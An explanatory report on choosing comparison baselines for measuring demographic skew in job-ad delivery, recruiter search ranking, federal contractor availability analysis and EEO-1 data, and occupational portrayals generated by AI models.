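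To measure the skew, an evaluator needs a substitute for the applicants. Researchers and companies have tried using the people who could have seen the ad, the people who match a recruiter's search, or the audience of a second, similar ad.

### The people eligible to see an ad

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over the delivery of housing ads, and settled the same month. Under the settlement Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience. That audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days.

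*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's calculation. An impression is one showing of an ad.

1. Find the eligible ratio, which is a group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received over the 30 days.
2. Find the delivery ratio, which is the group's share of this ad's impressions.
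3. Take the difference between the two ratios for each group, ignoring the sign, add up the differences and divide by two.

Meta calls the result the variance. It is the smallest fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match, and is unrelated to variance in statistics. If the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, and the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is (10 + 10) / 2, or 10%.

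The baseline counts impressions, so heavy users count more. If 1,000 eligible women saw 300 ads each last month and 1,000 eligible men saw 200 each, the eligible ratio is 60% women, although half of the eligible people are men. This makes sense as a measure of how many chances the platform had to show the ad to each group, but it gives little weight to job seekers who rarely open the app.

To reduce the variance, the system changes the advertiser's bid in the auction that decides which ad a user sees. It raises the bid for users whose viewing would probably bring the distribution closer to the baseline and, in one version, lowers it for others. The model that makes this choice receives the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the user's activity, but not the user's gender or race. In a two-week test of the version that could raise or lower bids, Meta reduced the share of housing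 ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race, compared with ads outside the test.

The settlement set a minimum share of housing ads, called coverage, that had to stay within each threshold. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the outside reviewer that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Variance within | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
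|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Its margin for race was wider than in the last four months of 2023, when Guidehouse found 82.3% of the larger ads within the 10% threshold. Guidehouse computed its coverage figures from totals that Meta supplied, so their exact match with Meta's figures is only limited confirmation. Guidehouse also tested Meta's procedure on artificial data.

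The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the court would oversee compliance through June 27, 2026, a date that has now passed. Meta may still run the VRS without a legal duty to do so, but anyone who relies on it now should ask Meta whether it still runs and which thresholds it has to meet.

### What an ad can do and still pass

An ad can have a variance of only 10% even if nobody in one group sees it. Suppose the eligible ratio is 10% Black, 20% Hispanic, 60% White and 10% other, but 0% of the ad's impressions go to Black users, 20% to Hispanic users, 70% to White users and 10% to others. The differences add up to 20 points and the variance is half that, or 10%, so the ad passes. An evaluator who uses this metric should also report each group's delivery ratio divided by its eligible ratio, which here would be zero for Black users.

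In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found other gaps in the settlement's terms. With a balanced baseline, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. Coverage also counts ads rather than people, so a small campaign matters as much as a huge one. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could have left most impressions uncorrected and still have met the 81% target for race, though the paper doesn't show that it did.

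They also tested the system from outside by running each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. The ads were for things like golf and a hair product, because Meta can reject a real housing ad that lacks the label. Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for a day. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the VRS, but with it the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was mostly within 5% with or without the VRS.

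The auditors could not see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that had the VRS on. This makes the VRS look better, since those ads are bound to lie close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. The auditors had uploaded lists of voters that were half Black and half White, and Meta matched more of the White voters to accounts. The matched audience was about 43% Black, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%.

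That check also shows that the result depends on the stage at which the baseline is set. An ad with 43% Black viewers is on target compared with the matched accounts, but seven percentage points short compared with the list the advertiser uploaded, because some people on that list were not matched to accounts before the auction began.

The result for the employment label is more worrying for an evaluator of job ads. Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. When the auditors labeled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, compared with 43% to 44% under the housing label and 60% to 65% with no label. The variance stayed above 10%. This test used one ad, repeated three times per label, so it can't establish how the VRS treats job ads in general, but it is a good reason not to apply the housing results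 to job ads.

Alignment was closer with the VRS on, but ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Because a disparity can shrink without more people in either group seeing the ad, an evaluation of ad delivery should report how many people in each group saw it as well as each group's share.

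This loss of reach was avoidable. When the auditors split the same $20 evenly among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, they reached more people in every group than with the VRS in nearly all comparisons. Employers in the United States can't do this themselves because platforms don't let them target job ads by demographic group, but a platform could do it for them.

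### Targeting and missing labels

Using the eligible audience as the baseline means accepting the advertiser's targeting as given. Timmaraju and colleagues defend this partly by noting that Meta already restricts targeting for housing, job and credit ads. They also say that one can view targeting as a kind of qualification, so that everyone in the targeted audience deserves an equal chance of seeing the ad.

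That view is hard to accept for a job ad. Suppose 30% of the qualified workers in a metropolitan area are Black, but the employer advertises only in suburbs where 10% are. An ad that reaches an audience 10% Black has a variance of zero because the platform has added no skew, but the employer has excluded most of the qualified Black workers. To test the employer's choice, an evaluator has to compare the eligible audience with the relevant labor market. Using the eligible audience as the baseline repeats the mistake in *Olson's Dairy Queens*, where the employer's expert drew the market around the people the company had already hired.

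Corpus and Koenecke's audit involved an advertiser that rejected the eligible audience as its baseline. They worked with a US state agency that was using Google Ads to publicize a website for people starting a business. Women own 39% of US businesses, but the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population. Between April and November 2024, delivery consistently skewed toward users whom Google labeled male. If women had received 43% of the impressions, their share would have been below the population baseline but above their share of current business owners.

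The agency's choice suits its purpose, since matching current owners would have kept women at 39% of the audience for a program meant to stop the gap from widening. But falling short of that baseline does not show that Google's algorithm caused the skew, because these were search ads, which appear only when someone types in a relevant phrase. If fewer women than men search for help with starting a business, women will make up less than half of the audience even if Google treats every search alike.

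Missing demographic labels make both kinds of claim less certain. Google labels users male, female or unknown, and the unknown users are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Suppose an ad reaches 450 men, 350 women and 200 unknown users. Women are 44% of the labeled users, but their true share could be anywhere from 35% to 55%, so against a 50% baseline we can't tell whether women are under- or overrepresented. In early 2025, the agency divided its budget among separate campaigns without excluding unknown users, which reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only the labeled groups.

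Meta leaves users of unknown gender out of its calculation. It has no self-reported data on race, so it estimates each user's race from their surname and ZIP code and assigns a group when the estimated probability reaches 50%. Guidehouse found that the variance and coverage figures are sensitive to that cutoff, but accepted 50% because it is standard practice. A user whose surname and ZIP code both suggest the wrong group is counted in that group in both the eligible ratio and the delivery ratio, so the two ratios can agree while both are wrong. An evaluator with estimated labels should at least repeat the calculation with other cutoffs.

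### The people who match a recruiter's search

Recruiters also search for candidates directly, and the natural baseline for a search is everyone who meets its criteria. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes how LinkedIn used this baseline in its recruiter search. The company re-ranked results so that the gender mix near the top resembled the mix among everyone who qualified.

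The constraint applies at every position in the list. If a group's share of the qualified pool is p, the first k results must include at least pk members of that group, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. For example, if women are 40% of the pool, the first five results must include exactly two women, and the first ten exactly four. A list with all four women in positions seven to ten has the right total but fails at position five, and a recruiter who stopped reading there would see no women. One way to build a list that meets the constraint is to work down from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring candidate whose group is still within its limits.

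LinkedIn reported that the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, with no statistically significant change in its business metrics, and it deployed the method to all users of the recruiter product. The increase mostly confirms that the re-ranking satisfied its constraint. The lack of a significant change in business metrics is more informative, because it suggests that recruiters did not find the new lists noticeably less useful.

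Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search for candidates in a database of more than 180,000 CVs, with names, photos and gender hidden. Since 2023, they have first seen a list generated by a recommendation model, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares the model's lists with the recruiters' own choices for 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025.

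Their metric is women's selection rate divided by men's, with the qualified people in the database taking the place of applicants.

The model's lists were less balanced by gender than the ones recruiters made by hand. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the model's recommendations first and then searched for more people themselves. This is encouraging for human oversight, but recruiters decided for each job whether to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. Some of the difference in gender balance may therefore come from the jobs themselves. Comparing the model's lists with the recruiters' final choices for the same jobs is less affected by this problem.

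A qualified pool is also an imperfect baseline, because earlier recommendations affect who looks qualified. Suppose a search for engineering managers matches 1,000 people, 400 of them women. Over the next year, a recommender helps 100 engineers get their first management job, 90 of them men. The same search now matches 1,100 people, and women's share has fallen from 40% to 37%. A ranking that reproduces the 37% share satisfies LinkedIn's constraint but passes on the earlier skew.

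Training data can create a similar loop. Jobindex trained its model on candidates' responses to jobs recruiters had sent them, so the data covered only people recruiters had contacted. Evaluators can look for these effects by recomputing the pool with looser criteria, such as including engineers who have the relevant skills whether or not they have held the title. If women's share rises a lot, the criteria need as much scrutiny as the ranking.

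### Two ads for similar jobs

The third method avoids estimating a pool. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ran pairs of ads for jobs that required similar qualifications but whose existing workforces had different gender mixes. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where a larger share were women. Both ads in a pair ran at the same time, with the same target audience and budget.

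This resembles a paired test, except that the job changes instead of the person. The audiences for both ads have the same share of women, of people online that day and of people able to drive. If the platform still shows the Instacart ad to a larger share of women, qualifications can't explain the difference.

The standard-deviation test works here with a small change, because both shares are now samples. Suppose each ad reaches 2,000 people, and women make up 45% of one audience and 35% of the other. The combined share is 40%, so the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 10-point gap is about 6.5 standard deviations.

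The audit found gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but found no such skew on LinkedIn. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites these results as evidence that a platform's optimization can reproduce occupational gender gaps whatever targeting the advertiser chooses.

Matching removes differences in qualification but not in interest. If women click on Instacart's ads more often, a system that maximizes clicks will show them more of those ads. An evaluator may still object because the women who would have preferred the other job didn't get to see it, but the test alone doesn't distinguish learned preference from stereotype.

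It also misses any skew that both ads share. If a platform shows both driver ads to an audience that is 30% women, and women are half of those eligible, the difference between the ads is zero but the shortfall against the eligible audience is 20 percentage points. An audit can use the matched pair to test whether the platform treats similar jobs differently, and the eligible audience to test whether women are underrepresented in the audiences for both ads.

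Comparing ads for dissimilar jobs is less conclusive. The campaign group Global Witness ran test ads on Facebook in six countries, and KVIA reported that ads for mechanics went mostly to men while ads for preschool teachers went mostly to women. Meta could reply that few women are trained mechanics, an explanation the Domino's and Instacart pair was designed to rule out.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless found the evidence sufficient to rule in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). Meta had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. Only the platform has full records of who was eligible and who saw each ad, so it is much better placed than an outside auditor to test whether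 qualifications explain the gap.

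## Turning the chosen population into a number

Even after choosing a comparison population, an evaluator may have more than one percentage to work with. For example, a company that needs a supervisor can hire from outside or promote someone from the factory floor. Women might be 20% of the qualified people outside the company and 40% of the employees who could be promoted. To judge whether the company has too few female supervisors, the evaluator has to weight and combine the two figures.

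US federal contractors did this calculation for decades. Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965, barred them from discriminating and required "affirmative action" to promote equal opportunity. Under the rules that followed, a contractor outside the construction industry with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 had to estimate the availability of women and minorities for each type of job, then compare the estimate with its own staff. The government revoked the order in 2025 and withdrew the rules in 2026, but anyone can still use the method, and it shows where an analyst can raise or lower a baseline.

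### The steps of an availability analysis

The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, or OFCCP, wrote and enforced the rules. It defined availability as the number of qualified women or minorities available for a group of jobs, "expressed as a percentage of all qualified persons available". The contractor reached that percentage in six steps:

1. Group similar jobs. A job group combined titles with "similar content, wage rates, and opportunities", where opportunities included training, promotion and pay.
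2. Define a reasonable recruitment area for each job group. This was the area from which the contractor "usually seeks or reasonably could seek workers".
3. Estimate external availability, the group's share of the people in that area who have the necessary skills.
4. Estimate internal availability, the group's share of the employees whom the contractor could promote, transfer or train. An employee counted as trainable if training that the contractor could reasonably provide would make them ready to move within the year.
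5. Weight the two shares and add them.
6. Compare the result with the group's share of incumbents.

The fifth step is a weighted average:

availability = w × E + (1 − w) × I

Here E is the external share, I is the internal share, and w is the weight on the outside world, between 0 and 1.

A contractor had to set a placement goal at least equal to women's availability if their share of the incumbents was lower than one would reasonably expect given that availability, according to OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026). The regulation did not specify how large the gap had to be. Many contractors used an 80% test, which a job group failed if women's share of the incumbents was below 80% of their availability. The four-fifths rule uses the same fraction but compares two selection rates, while this test compares a share of the incumbents with an estimate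 of availability.

### How the weights decide the result

Suppose 20% of the company's supervisors are women. With the shares above, two plausible sets of weights give opposite results:

| Weights (outside/inside) | Availability | 80% of availability | Result for a job group that is 20% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26% | 20.8% | Fails |
| 90/10 | 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22% | 17.6% | Passes |

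The result changes when the outside weight is 75%. Availability is then 25%, and 80% of that is 20%, which is what the company has. If women were 20% of both pools, the weights would make no difference, so an analyst should check how far apart the two shares are before spending time on the weights.

Like the four-fifths rule, the 80% test ignores how many people were counted. If the company has 50 supervisors, 10 of them women, the expected number of women at 26% availability is 13. The shortfall of three is only about one standard deviation, which chance could easily explain. If it has 1,000 supervisors, 200 of them women, the shortfall is 4.3 standard deviations at 26% availability and 1.5 at 22%, so at that size the weights also decide the outcome of the standard-deviation test.

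The regulation told contractors to consider both shares but gave no formula for weighting them. The best evidence for the weights is how the company filled its recent openings. If it hired 28 of its last 40 supervisors from outside and promoted 12, the weights should be 70/30. This evidence is less reliable when there are few openings, because one appointment can change the result. Seven outside hires in ten openings also give 70/30, but eight would lower the availability to 24% and the threshold to 19.2%, and the company would pass.

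A company's recent record can also hide the problem the evaluator is looking for. Suppose the company used to promote half of its supervisors from the floor, then began hiring mostly from outside as more women joined the floor. Using weights of 90/10 would reflect its current practice accurately but assume that the change was legitimate. With the old 50/50 weights, availability would be 30%. An evaluator who finds a shift like this should report both figures and ask why the company changed its policy.

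The weights should also cover the same period as the staff being judged. Current staff may have joined over twenty years, under several different policies, so comparing recent appointments with weights from the same years is cleaner, as with the new teachers in *Hazelwood*.

### Other places to steer the answer

Job groups can hide a gap if they are too broad. Suppose a company has 20 engineers, 2 of them women, and 80 designers, 48 of them women. Women's availability is 25% for the engineering jobs and 50% for the design jobs. If both titles were in one job group, the rules required the company to weight each title's availability by that title's share of the group's employees, which gives 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 50%, or 45%. Women hold 50% of the jobs in the group, so it passes, even though the company has only two female engineers and 25% availability would imply five.

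Very narrow job groups can hide a gap too. If 20 of 100 technicians are women and availability is 30%, the shortfall is 2.2 standard deviations. An analyst who divides the technicians into five groups of 20, each with four women, gets five shortfalls of about one standard deviation and can report that none is significant.

The internal pool is probably the easiest part to manipulate, because nobody outside the company can check it. In the supervisor example, the floor has 60 men and 40 women, all of whom could become supervisors after a short course. Suppose the company counts only the 20 men and 5 women who have already taken the course. Internal availability falls from 40% to 20%, the same as the external figure, so overall availability is 20% whatever the weights. The company then appears to have exactly the expected share of female supervisors.

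The OFCCP regulation addressed this problem by barring contractors from defining the internal pool or the recruitment area in a way that had the effect of excluding women or minorities. It also required a brief written reason for each choice. Writing down the reason is a good habit for any evaluator because it lets readers question the choice. If the reason is "we count only people with the certificate," a reader can ask who got to take the course.

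An evaluator of an AI system should first check which of the two pools the system screened. If a model screens only outside applicants for supervisor posts, 20% of whom are women, and women are 20% of those it advances, the model has introduced no gap. Comparing its result with the 26% composite would show a six-point gap, but that gap comes from including promotions, which the model did not handle. The composite suits a claim about how the company fills these jobs overall.

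### Where the percentages come from

Analysts in the United States mostly rely on two government sources for the external share. The Census Bureau's Equal Employment Opportunity tabulation breaks down detailed occupations by sex, race and ethnicity for local areas, using several years of survey responses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes occupation tables every year, which are more up to date but describe the whole country. An employer's applicant logs also reflect its recruiting, so they can't replace these sources.

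Even within one source, the analyst has a choice of populations. A Commonwealth of Pennsylvania guide for contractors offered three tables of external availability for different situations. One covered the whole labor force, another 471 separate occupations, and the third nine broad job categories. A contractor looking for accountants could get three different percentages, and only the one for the occupation would come close to describing the people who had the skills.

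#### Old data

The occupation figures in the Pennsylvania guide came from the 2000 census. Figures that old can reverse a finding even when the workforce has changed gradually. Women's share of executive and senior manager jobs at large US companies rose from 29.2% to 34.5% in the decade to 2023, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). A company where women held 31% of those jobs would be above a baseline based on the earlier figure but below one based on the 2023 figure.

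The most extreme example is in construction, where the government set the goals itself. In 1978 OFCCP set a goal for women to work 6.9% of the hours in every construction trade, from painting to crane operation, everywhere in the country. The same figure still applied at the start of 2025.

#### Occupational codes that do not fit

Broad categories combine jobs with very different workforces. The EEO-1, a form on which employers reported the make-up of their staff to the EEOC, has one category for all professionals. If an area has 1,000 nurses, 88% of them women, and 1,000 engineers, 16% of them women, the combined group is 52% women, which is far too low for nurses and far too high for engineers. OFCCP still let contractors with fewer than 150 employees use the EEO-1 categories as their job groups. According to Olson and Savage, many large companies also complained that the categories did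 not match their internal structures.

The 34.5% figure carries the same risk for someone evaluating stories about chief executives. It looks like another estimate of the share that Zheng and colleagues put at 33.0%, but it also includes other executives and senior managers, and it covers only companies that had to file the form.

New jobs may have no occupation code. An analyst who needs figures for people who test AI models for dangerous behavior might instead use those for software developers or for information security analysts. If the two give different results, the analyst should report both, since neither is clearly right.

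#### Small areas

The Pennsylvania guide warned that sampling errors could be large for occupations with few workers. This is a problem for the standard-deviation test, which treats the baseline as exact. If a survey reached 40 people in an occupation in one county and 10 of them were Black, the estimated Black share would be 25%, with a range of roughly 12% to 38% after allowing for sampling error.

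Suppose a local employer has hired 200 people for that occupation, 36 of them (18%) Black. At 25%, the usual formula gives an expected count of 50 and a shortfall of 2.3 standard deviations, enough to raise suspicion. But both percentages come from samples, so the calculation should include the uncertainty in both. The standard deviation of their difference is then √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/40)), or 7.5 percentage points, so the seven-point gap is less than one standard deviation.

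A larger area gives a steadier figure but includes people who could not realistically take the job. OFCCP faced this trade-off with its goal for women in construction, and chose a single national figure because the industry had too few women for census data to support local ones. That choice was defensible in 1978, but the long failure to revisit it is much harder to defend. An evaluator in the same position can calculate the baseline for the county, the metropolitan area and the state, and check whether the conclusion holds for all three.

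#### Group labels that differ

Two tables can use the same label for different groups. In the Pennsylvania tables, a Hispanic person counts only as Hispanic, whatever their race. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts Hispanic people in a racial category. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, of whom 60 are White and not Hispanic, 20 are White and Hispanic, 15 are Black and not Hispanic, and 5 are Black and Hispanic. The White share is 60% by Pennsylvania's method and 80% by the Bureau's. If an evaluation assigns each person to exactly one category and "Hispanic" is one of them, 60% is the right baseline. Using 80% would produce a 20-point gap even if the outputs matched the workforce exactly.

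Labels also change over time. The EEOC (2026) listed many such changes when it proposed to abolish its workforce reports. The first EEO-1 form had four minority groups, and people with origins in Southeast Asia or the Indian subcontinent belonged to none of them. Forms for governments and schools in 1973 and 1974 put these people in the White category. In 1978 the EEO-1 moved people of Southeast Asian origin to "Asian or Pacific Islander". A chart of Asian employment across those years could show a jump even if no employer had hired anyone.

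The method of assigning labels changed as well. In 1966 the agency told employers to classify workers by looking at them and discouraged asking. In late 2005 it began to prefer that workers identify themselves. Evaluators of image models label by appearance, much like employers in 1966, because a generated face can't identify itself. They then compare the counts with census figures, which come from self-reports. Some people who call themselves Hispanic or multiracial would look White to a labeler, so a set of portraits that matched the population could still appear to have too many White people.

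Combining groups also loses information. OFCCP's rules generally let contractors treat all minorities as one group. Suppose availability for a job group of 100 people is 15% for Black workers, 10% for Asian workers and 5% for Hispanic workers, or 30% in total. If the contractor employs 3 Black, 22 Asian and 5 Hispanic workers in that job group, their combined share is also 30%, so the combined comparison shows no gap. The rules made an exception where particular groups had substantial disparities, but the analyst had to calculate the separate figures to find them.

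### The end of the contractor rules

On January 21, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14173, which revoked the 1965 order. The Labor Department then proposed to withdraw the regulations, and its final rule took effect on October 26, 2026. Contractors no longer have to produce availability analyses or placement goals for women and minorities. Most had already stopped, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* (2026).

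The department gave four reasons. The regulations existed only to carry out an order that the President had revoked. The goals pushed employers to consider race and sex when hiring, which the department considers a violation of Title VII and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Congress had never clearly authorized the affirmative-action requirements. And withdrawing them would make federal contracting cheaper.

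The dispute over the second reason matters for choosing a baseline. The regulations were based on the assumption that, without discrimination, a contractor's workforce would over time generally reflect the labor pools it drew on. The department replied that free people have no reason to spread themselves evenly across occupations, and that little can be inferred about a disparity's cause from the disparity alone. National Nurses United, a union, argued that such disparities come from government policies and employer practices that concentrate particular groups in particular jobs.

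Neither claim fits availability analysis very well. One group that supported the withdrawal cited figures showing that some occupations, such as health care support, are 70% to 85% female, while others, such as construction, are 79% to 96% male, and attributed the pattern to individual choice. But a contractor's external availability counted only people with the skills for the job, so it already allowed for most differences in what people had trained to do. The group's argument would be a good one against comparing a construction firm with the general population. The union's argument has the opposite weakness. A gap between qualified people and employees can arise without anyone acting wrongly, because people choose employers for pay, location and reputation.

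Supporters of the rules also said that the goals were only a means of finding barriers. The National Women's Law Center and allied groups argued that a contractor only had to identify gaps and try to understand them, and the regulations did forbid contractors outside construction from treating goals as quotas. The department answered that the threat of enforcement mattered more than this ban. Since the 2020 fiscal year, it had issued more than 40 notices of violation to contractors that failed to do the analysis or to act on a shortage of minorities, including cases where it had not alleged that discrimination caused the shortage. That is not many for a nationwide program. A lawyer for contractors gave more direct evidence, telling the department that several dozen major corporations had set their hiring percentages to match their applicant or availability figures. But this is one person's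 account, and the department did not say how common the practice was.

Availability began as a reference, and the placement goal made it a target. An employer can use the availability figure to look for a broken recruiting process without using it to choose a person. But the rules required both the measurement and the goal, so it was hard for an employer to measure availability without feeling pressure to meet the goal.

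### The end of the EEO-1

The EEOC began collecting the EEO-1 in 1966. Private employers with at least 100 workers, and some federal contractors with at least 50, had to file it every year. They reported the number of workers in each of ten job categories by sex and by race or ethnicity. The form typically covered more than 50 million employees at 73,000 employers, according to Olson and Savage.

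In July 2026 the agency's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. On December 8 they approved the final rule by the same margin, as the Associated Press reported in WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The agency also rescinded the Uniform Guidelines, which were still under White House review in October.

The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports encourage people to assume that discrimination explains any disparity, and that employers respond by managing their numbers. In a July press release, the EEOC (2026) estimated the cost to employers at almost $275 million a year. In its written proposal, the agency added that employers could make the opposite mistake of concluding from balanced numbers that they had done nothing wrong. The promotions in *Connecticut v. Teal* showed that this warning is sound, but it is a reason to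 read the numbers carefully and only a weak reason to stop collecting them.

Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, said the agency would lose a way to tell whether one worker's complaint was part of a pattern. She cited a lawsuit that accused a waste company, Allied Services, of routinely rejecting qualified women who applied to drive garbage trucks. The EEO-1 data showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years. Karla Gilbride, the agency's former general counsel, said in NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) that the data helped investigators decide quickly which employers to look at.

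The Allied Services figure is an observed count, and its meaning depends on what share of the qualified drivers in the area were women. If the share was 5%, we would expect two or three women among 50 employees, and finding one would be unremarkable. If it was 20%, we would expect ten, and the shortfall would be more than three standard deviations. The EEO-1 was therefore good for choosing where to investigate but weak as proof. It was more useful as a baseline when the EEOC added up the forms, because an employer could then compare its staff with those of others in its industry.

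### The baseline data that remain

The final rule also ends the forms numbered EEO-2 to EEO-6, according to the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow's *Department of Labor Eliminates Reporting of Critical Workforce Composition Data* (2026). The EEO-5 covered the staff of public school districts, so anyone who repeated the *Hazelwood* comparison today would lose a source of figures for neighboring districts. An evaluator can still use several others:

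| Source | What is left | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Census and Bureau of Labor Statistics tables | Both rules leave these alone | They describe workers in an occupation, not applicants |
| EEO-1 totals | Public figures up to 2023 | The EEOC collected the 2024 data but had not published it by July 2026 |
| Companies' own EEO-1 forms | 60 of the S&P 100 published theirs in 2025 | Another 24 stopped that year, and no new federal forms will follow |
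| State reports | California, Illinois and some other states require similar ones | They cover only those states |
| Employers' internal records | Title VII still requires records relevant to a discrimination investigation | Outsiders can rarely see them |

The Census Bureau has produced its Equal Employment Opportunity tabulation for federal enforcement agencies, including the EEOC and OFCCP. Those agencies now have less use for it, so new editions may not come out regularly. Evaluators could still build a similar table from the underlying census surveys, but it would take more work.

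The changes may harm applicant logs the most, though neither rule abolishes them. The Labor Department has withdrawn its requirement that contractors record each applicant's sex, race and ethnicity where possible. The EEOC proposal kept the general duty to preserve employment records but removed requirements to sort them by race and sex. An employer could therefore keep a complete list of everyone a screening model judged and still be unable to calculate a selection rate for any group. WGAU's report suggests that major companies will probably keep collecting demographic data anyway. Still, a reviewer should find out whether the logs will include this data before a model goes into use, because nobody can reliably add it afterward.

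## People invented by a model: what current studies compare them with

Researchers also use labor statistics to judge people who never held a job, such as the chefs in a model's stories or the engineers in its pictures. Most of these audits follow the procedure that Zheng and colleagues used for chief executives:

1. Write a prompt that names an occupation but leaves out the person's gender, race and age.
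2. Run it many times, starting afresh each time so that the model can't balance one answer against the last.
3. Label the person in each output.
4. Compare the shares of the labels with a baseline.

### Measuring the distance from a baseline

Percentage points are easy to read for two genders, but an audit of several racial groups in dozens of occupations produces hundreds of gaps. Some researchers therefore combine the gaps for an occupation into one score, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Let p be a group's share of the outputs, q its share under the baseline, and m the average of the two. Then

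JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

where each sum runs over all the groups. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no group in common.

Suppose 90% of the outputs are women and the baseline is 33% women. Averaging the two gives 61.5% women and 38.5% men. The sum for the outputs is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.615) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.385), or about 0.30. The same sum for the baseline, with 33% and 67% in place of 90% and 10%, is about 0.24. The score is the average of the two sums, 0.27. With a baseline of 50% women, the same outputs would score 0.15.

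The score doesn't show which group is overrepresented. Against a 50% baseline, outputs that are 90% women and outputs that are 90% men both score 0.15. A gap of the same size also scores higher near 0% or 100%. The gap between 50% and 60% scores about 0.007, while the gap between 0% and 10% scores about 0.05. Readers therefore still need the shares. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula, and some papers use a different logarithm base or take the square root.

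### US workforce statistics

The US workforce is the usual baseline, and researchers used it before image generators existed. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2015 study that found Google Image Search results underrepresented women in many occupations and exaggerated existing gender stereotypes.

Two audits from 2023 applied similar methods to image generators. In *Stable Bias*, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues compared images from DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion with US labor statistics. The images roughly followed the demographics of the workforce but underrepresented marginalized groups. At Microsoft, Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi found that neutral job prompts produced almost no images of some groups. Developers have since replaced the models in both audits.

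Van der Linden and colleagues turned to text. They collected more than 1.5 million profiles of people in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, and compared them with 2023 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Every prompt placed the person "in the United States", which makes the US workforce a more natural comparison than it would be for a prompt that named no country. (These models are no longer the newest either, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.)

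Women are 23% of US chefs but were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the model-generated profiles, depending on the model. In Gemini 2.5's profiles, 85% of software developers were women, compared with 20% in the workforce. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles differed from that in the workforce. In 20 of those 27, women were the majority in the profiles but not in the workforce.

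The models' profiles also varied much less than a real workforce does. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. A model that does this will be far from the baseline for any mixed occupation. If 36% of the real workers are women, an all-male set is 36 percentage points off and an all-female set is 64 points off.

Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish a general shift across occupations from an exaggeration of the differences between them. Suppose women's real shares in three occupations are 20%, 50% and 80%. A model that produces 30%, 60% and 90% has shifted every occupation toward women, while one that produces 5%, 50% and 95% has exaggerated the existing differences. The exaggerated set is more stereotyped, even though its average gap from the real shares is zero.

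The choice of summary statistic can reverse the direction of a disparity, even when the outputs and the baseline stay the same. Averaged over the 41 occupations, women were slightly overrepresented in the profiles. But the regression that van der Linden and colleagues fitted to the combined data put women 6.1 points below the baseline in an occupation with a typical share of women.

The gaps for race were larger. Compared with the baseline, White workers were underrepresented by about 31 points on average and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Some of the White shortfall is probably because the Bureau also counts Hispanic workers in a racial category, whereas the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of profiles.

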